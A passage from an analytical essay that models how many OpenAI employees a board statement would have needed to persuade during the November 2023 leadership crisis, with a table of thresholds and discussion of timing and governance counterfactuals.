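| Harm of a collapse, relative to the benefit of a lasting removal (D) | Share of staff the statement must persuade |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 83% |

If employees thought a collapse would be five times as bad as a lasting removal would be good, the directors would have had to persuade about 640 of the 770 employees. A two-page statement is unlikely to do that in a weekend, especially when many readers stand to lose the chance to sell shares. But the assumption about risk is harsh. If OpenAI could have survived losing up to half its staff, persuading half would have been enough, however bad employees thought a collapse would be.

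Publication would therefore probably have helped the directors, most likely by giving them time, but it would not have made them safe. Only a handful of people resigned on Friday, and Microsoft did not announce its offer until overnight on Sunday. If a few hundred employees had spent the weekend undecided, the directors might have been able to offer an independent inquiry before the letter gained many signatures. Altman might still have come back, but the employees would have known what the inquiry was about.

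The experiment is least useful for judging whether the directors acted too late, because it holds the evidence fixed. If they had set written rules in 2022, they would have had different evidence to publish by November 2023, showing either that the chief executive had clearly broken the rules or that he had kept them.
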